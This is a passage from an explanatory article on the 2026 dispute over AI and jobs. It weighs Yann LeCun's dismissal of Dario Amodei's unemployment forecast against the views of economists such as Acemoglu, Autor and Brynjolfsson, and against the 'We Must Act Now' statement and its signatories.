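In May he added that chief executives "have a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". This is a good reason for suspicion, although warning that a product may cause mass unemployment could also put customers off. LeCun has an interest too. He is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion, according to Capacity, on the conviction that language models alone will never reach human-level reasoning. His company benefits if people think its rivals' models are limited, though in April he included himself among the people he said to ignore.

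Economists are not sure of the answer either. In *‘We are driving in the fog’*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Nela Richardson, chief economist of the payroll company ADP, calls much of the debate about AI and employment "guesswork". He also reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five ways of measuring how exposed a job is to AI. Those that estimate what AI could do in theory give systematically higher results than those that use records of what workers do with chatbots. The five measures differ most for telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, the jobs people most often think are at risk.

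Economists' forecasts also differ, though on balance they favour LeCun. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) cites a June Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists. Eight expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth. The five who expected losses may not have meant mass unemployment.

### What the recommended economists said

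Daron Acemoglu, the Nobel laureate at MIT, responded to Amodei's forecast in Business Insider on 22 April, four days after LeCun's first post. According to MIT, he was answering the entry-level version. Kashmir Reader's *Nobel economist challenges Anthropic CEO’s ‘white-collar bloodbath’ prediction* (2026) reports that he thinks such forecasts may underestimate how complex many office roles are. The newspaper's summary adds that displacement depends on how organisations adopt AI, whether they create new jobs and how wages respond.

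The argument that jobs include unlisted tasks answers the forecast better than LeCun's does, because it concerns the jobs Amodei was talking about. If a junior analyst does a lot of work that her job description leaves out, AI that can do only the listed tasks can't replace her. This argument doesn't depend on history, but it would fail if AI could also do the unlisted tasks.

By July Acemoglu sounded more worried. He told Guggenheim (2026), for the Washington Post newsletter *AI & Tech Brief*, that 10 percent job displacement within the next decade was likely. The newsletter's one-line summary doesn't define displacement. If it means 10 percent of today's jobs, that is about 16 million, compared with 13 million if half of all white-collar workers under 35 lost theirs. Acemoglu's forecast is much milder for beginners, because it covers every kind of work and a period twice as long as Amodei's.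 Still, Acemoglu, an economist LeCun had recommended, thought 10 percent was likely, which is half the 20 percent LeCun had called ridiculously stupid.

David Autor, also at MIT, took part in a Wall Street Journal panel published on 28 June. MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* quotes him as saying that technology "automates, it complements and it creates new expertise and new work". He doesn't think we are heading for a world where "human judgment, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how have no economic value". Neither remark addresses what share of jobs might be lost or by when. Autor was rejecting the idea that AI will make human work worthless, which is the most extreme form of Amodei's general thesis. Of the named economists, he comes closest to LeCun's position.

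Erik Brynjolfsson's payroll study gives the entry-level version some support, since it found weak hiring of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. He has also told Fortune that many of Acemoglu's projections about AI and productivity puzzle him. People who follow LeCun's advice to listen to these economists will therefore have to choose between them.

### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 Brynjolfsson and three other economists released a four-sentence statement warning that AI could transform the economy. More than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it at its release, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later, nearly 2,000 had signed.

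At least three of LeCun's five economists signed. Brynjolfsson was an organiser, and Acemoglu provided a comment for the launch. In *We Must Act Now* (2026), the MIT Stone Center says its co-directors signed, and Autor is one of them. Reports of the launch don't name Philippe Aghion or Andrew McAfee. Ethier (2026), in *Dozens Of B-School Profs Warn*, found four professors from MIT's business school on the list. McAfee wasn't among them, but he is a research scientist there and Ethier counted only professors. The list also grew almost tenfold later.

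The statement says AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". This could bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" in a much shorter time, with risks "including large-scale job displacement" as well as big gains in living standards. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes the statement's broad support to its being "tight and vague". The statement doesn't mention entry-level, white-collar or tech jobs, and Silicon Canals points out that it doesn't forecast net employment, so signing it didn't commit anyone to Amodei's numbers.

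It does support his point about speed. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, said in the release that steam, electricity and computers "each gave societies decades to adapt", and that AI may give us only a few years. Korinek was working at Anthropic while on leave from the University of Virginia, so his support for its chief executive's view isn't independent. Acemoglu has no such tie, and he was harsher about the AI industry, writing on X that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence was "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". He was criticising what AI companies are trying to build, which doesn't mean he expects them to succeed.

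Some economists thought the statement went too far. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that it asked policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and said he was glad nobody had tried to steer the development of the steam engine. Like LeCun, he compared AI to earlier technologies, but he was arguing against regulation and made no prediction about jobs.

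LeCun also signed. Silicon Canals and McKendrick (2026), in *A Call For AI Clarity, From Leading Thinkers And Doers*, both name him among the public signatories, though McKendrick still places him at Meta. Yoshua Bengio, one of the people LeCun had told the public to ignore on this subject, signed too. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes Bengio calling a drastic transformation of the economy "highly plausible".

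LeCun's signature is consistent with the literal wording of what he wrote in April. Large-scale displacement isn't the same as long-term mass unemployment, and a revolution can be bigger and faster than earlier ones without being qualitatively different. His signature is harder to reconcile with the phrase "just another technological revolution". If AI could change the economy more than industrialisation did, and much faster, the fact that earlier workers eventually found new jobs is weaker evidence that today's workers will find them in time.
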